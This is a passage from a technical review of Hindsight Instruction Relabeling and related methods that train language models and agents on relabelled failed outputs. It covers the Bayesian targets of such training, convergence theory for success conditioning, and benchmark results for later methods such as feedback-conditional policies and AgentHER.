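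The answer in Object Counting is a single number, so length can't be the problem. Zhang and colleagues' other explanation, that right-or-wrong feedback contains too little information, fits this task better.

The researchers tested this explanation with a more detailed instruction that gives the size of the error, such as "plus 1" for an answer of 5 to the fruit question. Accuracy on Object Counting rose from 65% to 92%.

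This is a large improvement, but because such feedback reveals the correct answer, the result doesn't show how well HIR works when the feedback indicates only that an answer is wrong. The fair comparison is with supervised fine-tuning, which scored 70%.

HIR still did 22 points better than that, probably because the new instructions turn wrong answers into useful counting practice. To produce 5 when the instruction is "plus 1", the model has to count six fruits and subtract one. Under the original instruction to generate a wrong answer, it could write almost any number without counting. Several different wrong answers to one question would also give the model several such exercises, whereas supervised fine-tuning has only one target per question.

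Zhang and colleagues ran this experiment on only one task, and it relies on numerical answers because their errors can be measured. If a model chooses "(A)" instead of "(C)", the only equivalent would be to name the right option. For Word Sorting, a checker could identify which words are in the wrong place, but the researchers did not try this.

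## What a model learns from relabelled failures

### The target of the training examples

The BigBench scores leave it unclear whether the models learned anything from the wrong answers. One way to approach this is to work out what a model would do if it fitted HIR's examples perfectly.

Suppose the current model gives output o to question q with probability π_old(o | q), and the checker accepts that output with probability P(correct | q, o). By Bayes' rule, a model that fitted the relabelled pairs perfectly would respond to the instruction to answer correctly with these probabilities:

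P(o | q, correct) = π_old(o | q) · P(correct | q, o) / P(correct | q)

The denominator is the old model's overall success rate on the question. It makes the probabilities add up to 1, so the new probability of an output is proportional to its old probability times its chance of passing the check. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for feedback of any kind, including written comments.

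Suppose the model answers a question with (A) 50% of the time, (B) 20% of the time and (C), the right answer, 30% of the time. With a perfect checker, the formula gives (C) a probability of 1. If the checker is wrong 10% of the time, the weights for (A), (B) and (C) are 0.05, 0.02 and 0.27, so (C) gets a probability of about 0.79.

Final-Answer RL has the same target. It keeps the outputs that pass the check, and each appears among them in proportion to the same product. The wrong answers that HIR also keeps affect only P(o | q, wrong), which nobody uses at test time. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point, for policies that pursue goals, that relabelling an attempt with a goal nobody will request is equivalent to discarding it.

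This equivalence assumes that the model fits its training data perfectly. If the checker were also perfect, the model would answer every training question correctly after one round, as long as it had some chance of doing so before. Real models learn from a few samples, fit them imperfectly and must then answer new questions. If wrong answers help, they must do so indirectly, by improving how the model learns under these conditions.

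Training on wrong answers may help a model give right ones because the same parameters handle both instructions, and predicting wrong answers well requires identifying the right answer so as to exclude it. On seven-object tracking, a model that gives all seven options equal probability has a loss of ln 7, or 1.95, on any stored answer. If it learned to find the right answer, its loss would fall to 0 on a stored right answer but only to ln 6, or 1.79, on a stored wrong one, since six options would still fit. Learning the task therefore reduces the loss on a wrong answer by about a thirteenth as much as on a right one. But FLAN-T5-large started at 6.6% accuracy on this task, so it produced about 14 wrong answers for every right one, and the wrong answers together could contribute as much to learning the task as the right ones.

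This may partly explain why HIR beat Final-Answer RL there, but it probably isn't the whole explanation, since supervised fine-tuning failed on the same task despite having plenty of correct answers to learn from.

The contrastive loss could also make a wrong answer less likely under the instruction to answer correctly, though a random batch rarely contains the same question with both that instruction and the instruction to answer incorrectly.

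Neither route can add to the training data a right answer that the model never sampled. If the model only answers (A) or (B), no training example has (C) as its answer. The model might still arrive at (C) by elimination, or by applying what it learned from other questions. Elimination doesn't help in Word Sorting because the number of possible wrong lists is enormous.

### Can this kind of training make a model worse?

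Eysenbach and colleagues prove that imitating relabelled outcomes can make a policy worse, and that repeating the procedure can make it worse each time. Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that imitating successes cannot lower the success rate. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about how the policy collects its data.

Eysenbach and colleagues analyse a policy that attempts many goals and is then trained on all the attempts pooled together. They show that this training amounts to two steps. The first averages the policy's behaviour across goals, because the pool contains everything the policy did in a given situation, whatever it was trying to achieve. The second makes each action more likely in proportion to how often it led to the desired goal. The second step always helps, but the averaging can do enough harm to leave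 the policy worse overall.

A simplified version of one of their examples shows how retraining on relabelled attempts can make a policy worse. Action 1 achieves a "green" goal 30% of the time, and action 3 achieves it 40% of the time. The policy takes action 3 when the goal is green and action 1 when the goal is blue. If it attempts both goals equally often, three in seven of the attempts that end in green used action 1. The retrained policy therefore takes action 1 about 43% of the time when the goal is green, and its success rate drops from 40% to about 36%. More data or a bigger network would not fix this.

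The problem is worst when different goals call for different actions in the same situation. It can be minor in practice. Eysenbach and colleagues corrected for the averaging on a standard set of simulated control tasks and gained a median of only 3%. The median gain was 149% when they skewed the actions in the data and 62% when they skewed the goals.

Russo considers a policy whose only goal is to succeed. There is then nothing to average, and Eysenbach and colleagues also find that the harm disappears in this case. HIR fits this case because it always samples under the instruction to answer correctly. Its two instructions call for opposite answers to the same questions, so sampling under both could have caused the harm that Eysenbach and colleagues describe, at least with a checker that makes mistakes.

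HIR departs from the theory by keeping old answers. The theory's guarantee compares the new model with whatever produced the data, which in HIR is a mixture of the current model and its weaker predecessors. A new model could beat that mixture and still be worse than the current model.

Russo also shows how small the improvement can be. It depends on how much the choice of action affects the chance of success:

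relative improvement ≥ (standard deviation of the actions' success rates / their mean)²

Suppose a policy chooses equally often between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. After one round of imitating its successes, it chooses the better option 50.5% of the time, and its overall success rate rises from 50% to 50.005%. Always choosing the better option would give 50.5%. Russo concludes that when imitating successes fails, it fails by barely changing the policy.

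Russo left open where repeated rounds would lead. In *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, Brun and Sun (2026) prove that, for a broad class of problems, the policy converges to the best policy that uses only actions the initial policy had some chance of taking. With the two options above, choosing the better one 99% of the time would take 230 rounds. For one-step problems like this, the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the precision required. For longer problems with discounted rewards, Brun and Sun prove a weaker bound: the number of rounds grows at most as a power of the precision, and the exponent depends on the problem.

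Such slow progress arises when the same action sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. HIR's script always gives the same answer the same verdict, so this problem would be more of a concern with human judges.

The convergence proof also assumes exact updates, as if the policy could learn from unlimited samples. A language model gives almost every string at least a tiny probability, so in principle it can nearly always produce the right answer. But if the right answer has a probability of one in a million, a model that samples a few answers per question will almost certainly never produce it.

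### A later test with written feedback

Luo and colleagues ran the closest later test of HIR's idea. They replaced the two instructions with written comments on the model's answers, such as that the reasoning is clear and the conclusion correct. They put each comment before the question and trained the model to produce the answer that received it. At test time, they gave the model a positive comment. They call the result a feedback-conditional policy.

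They started from Qwen2.5-7B, Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter model, and had it answer mathematics problems eight times each. They dropped problems where all eight answers were right or all were wrong, then kept one right and one wrong answer for each remaining problem. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote the comments. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
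|---|---|
| None | 27.0 |
| Right and wrong answers with comments, one fixed dataset | 28.8 |
| Right answers only, one fixed dataset | 30.4 |
| Right and wrong answers with comments, then fresh samples | 38.7 |
| GRPO | 38.4 |

With a fixed dataset, keeping the wrong answers gave slightly worse results than dropping them. This was also true on general reasoning questions, where keeping them scored 43.5% and dropping them scored 44.6%. Luo and colleagues suggest that training on unfiltered answers inevitably adds noise. The result is also consistent with wrong answers helping only indirectly. The comments contained much more information than HIR's two labels.

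The method did much better with fresh samples and matched GRPO, which used numerical scores from the same GPT-5-nano. How much the wrong answers contributed is unclear, because the comparison lacks a version that repeatedly samples answers and trains only on the right ones. Performance also depended on the settings, and the default configuration reached only 35.3%.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether the model behaves differently under different conditions, a check missing from the HIR paper. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, it scored 68.5% after a positive comment and 17.1% after a negative one, compared with 63.8% for the untrained model. It had clearly learned to use the comments, and learning to give bad answers on request had not stopped it from giving good ones. The low score does not mean it knew the right answers and avoided them, because the negative comment described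 the answer as incoherent and unfocused, and the model could fit that description by rambling. Its answers after the negative comment were more than twice as long as those after the positive one.

Richer feedback made training unstable. When the positive comments praised conciseness, the model wrote shorter answers, which earned more praise for conciseness, so the researchers had to remove comments about length. HIR's two fixed sentences avoid this problem, but the more informative instructions that Zhang and colleagues propose might not.

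### Is HIR reinforcement learning?

Zhang and colleagues present HIR as a supervised alternative to RLHF, a description that is fair for its loss function but much less so for its training loop.

A policy gradient algorithm, the family that includes PPO and GRPO, samples outputs and moves the model's weights in roughly this direction:

Σ A(o) · ∇ log π(o | p, q)

The gradient ∇ log π points towards weights that make the output more likely. The advantage A(o) measures how much better the output was than expected. Luo and colleagues observe that ordinary supervised training on a model's own samples is a policy gradient in which every advantage is 1.

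HIR's supervised loss does the same for right answers. The loss for the instruction to answer correctly leaves out wrong answers, as if they had a reward of 0. Russo proves that imitating successes moves the model in the same direction as REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient algorithm, if the model samples new answers after each step. HIR takes many steps on stored answers, so it follows that direction only at first.

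Luo and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is essentially interaction with an environment, and that numerical rewards are incidental. HIR is reinforcement learning by that standard, because the model tries answers, gets feedback and changes what it tries next. Calling it "without RL" makes sense only as shorthand for leaving out parts such as the value network and the drift penalty.

GRPO and HIR use failures differently. If one of four answers to a question is right, the average reward is 0.25. Before rescaling, GRPO gives the right answer an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong answer −0.25, so it directly makes the wrong answers less likely. HIR's supervised loss makes them more likely under a different instruction, and any effect under the original instruction depends on how the model generalizes. When all four answers are wrong, every GRPO advantage is 0 and the question provides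 no training signal, while HIR still has four examples to train on.

### Rewriting the task

Learning to produce a wrong answer to a logic puzzle has little direct value, because nobody wants one. In Hindsight Experience Replay, a robot that misses its goal learns to reach the place where it ended up, and someone may well want it to go there. Several later methods come closer to the robot's case by rewriting a failed task as a different one that a user might plausibly request.

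In *Replay Failures as Successes*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) relabel failed responses to instructions with several requirements, using a method they call Hindsight instruction Replay. Suppose a user asks for a two-paragraph critique in capital letters, and the model writes two paragraphs in lower case. The method deletes the requirement for capitals, so the response satisfies the shortened instruction. It samples six responses per instruction and replays two, giving priority to varied failures early in training and nearly successful ones later.

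The model then trains by reinforcement learning on both versions. The same response earns a reward of 0 under the original instruction and 1 under the shortened one, and the two instructions differ only in the deleted requirement. HIR's contrastive loss includes such a comparison only by chance.

On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions with checkable requirements, Meta's small model Llama-3.2-3B scored 71.2 before training, 79.1 after reinforcement learning that rewarded the share of requirements met, and 83.6 with Hindsight instruction Replay. Replaying failures at random gave a score of 79.9, so most of the advantage on this benchmark came from choosing which failures to replay. Random replay helped more on some other benchmarks. On MulDimIF, the model scored 77.6 without replay, 83.3 with random replay, and 84.9 with the full method.

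Deleting the requirements that a response missed is simple once a checker has identified them. Describing what an agent achieved over dozens of actions is harder, and a false description would train the agent to do the wrong thing.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Spinning Straw into Gold*, use a 70-billion-parameter model to read the runs of a 1-billion-parameter agent and list every goal the agent achieved, including extra goals in successful runs. Their method, Hindsight Supervised Learning, trains the agent on these runs as well as expert demonstrations. In unfamiliar rooms of ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, it raised the agent's success rate from 78.4% to 97.8%. With 800 demonstrations, the agent reached 83.6%, more than ordinary fine-tuning achieved with over 3,200. The gain was only about three points on WebShop, a simulated shopping site where each run can achieve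 one goal.

The relabelling model also marks which actions contributed to the new goal, and training ignores the others. This keeps the agent from learning pointless detours, but the new goal itself can still be wrong. Li and colleagues checked 200 relabelled runs by hand and found 180 correct. In one of the errors, the agent had cooled a tomato, but the new goal wrongly included putting it in the fridge.

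Relabelling only failed runs, and only with the last goal achieved, helped when demonstrations were scarce. With 800 demonstrations, it raised the success rate in unfamiliar rooms from 55.2% to 67.9%. With all the demonstrations, the rate was 70.2%, which is lower than with no relabelling. Much of the full method's benefit must therefore have come from intermediate goals and from runs that had already succeeded.

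*AgentHER*, which rewrites the user's request to fit a failed run, takes more precautions against false labels. It has a second language model check each new request, and it discards runs with serious reasoning errors. Together, these measures reduced the share of invalid requests from 5.9% to 2.9%. However, human raters judged more than a third of the rejected requests to be valid.

Across four models and two benchmarks, the method scored 7.6 to 11.4 points higher than training on successful runs alone. The experiments also tested a version that kept the original request and added a note that the attempt had failed, which is close to HIR's "wrong answer" instruction. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites.

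| Training data | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2 |
| Failed runs, unchanged | 13.9 |
| Failed runs with a note that they failed | 14.5 |
| Successful runs only | 17.8 |
| Successful runs, plus failed runs with new requests | 26.5 |

The note added only 0.6 points, and the gains for the other models were similarly small. This isn't a direct test of HIR, because the failed runs came from an older model, GPT-3.5, and the agent did not collect new ones between rounds of training. But the agent benefited far more from failed runs when the new request described what those runs had achieved.
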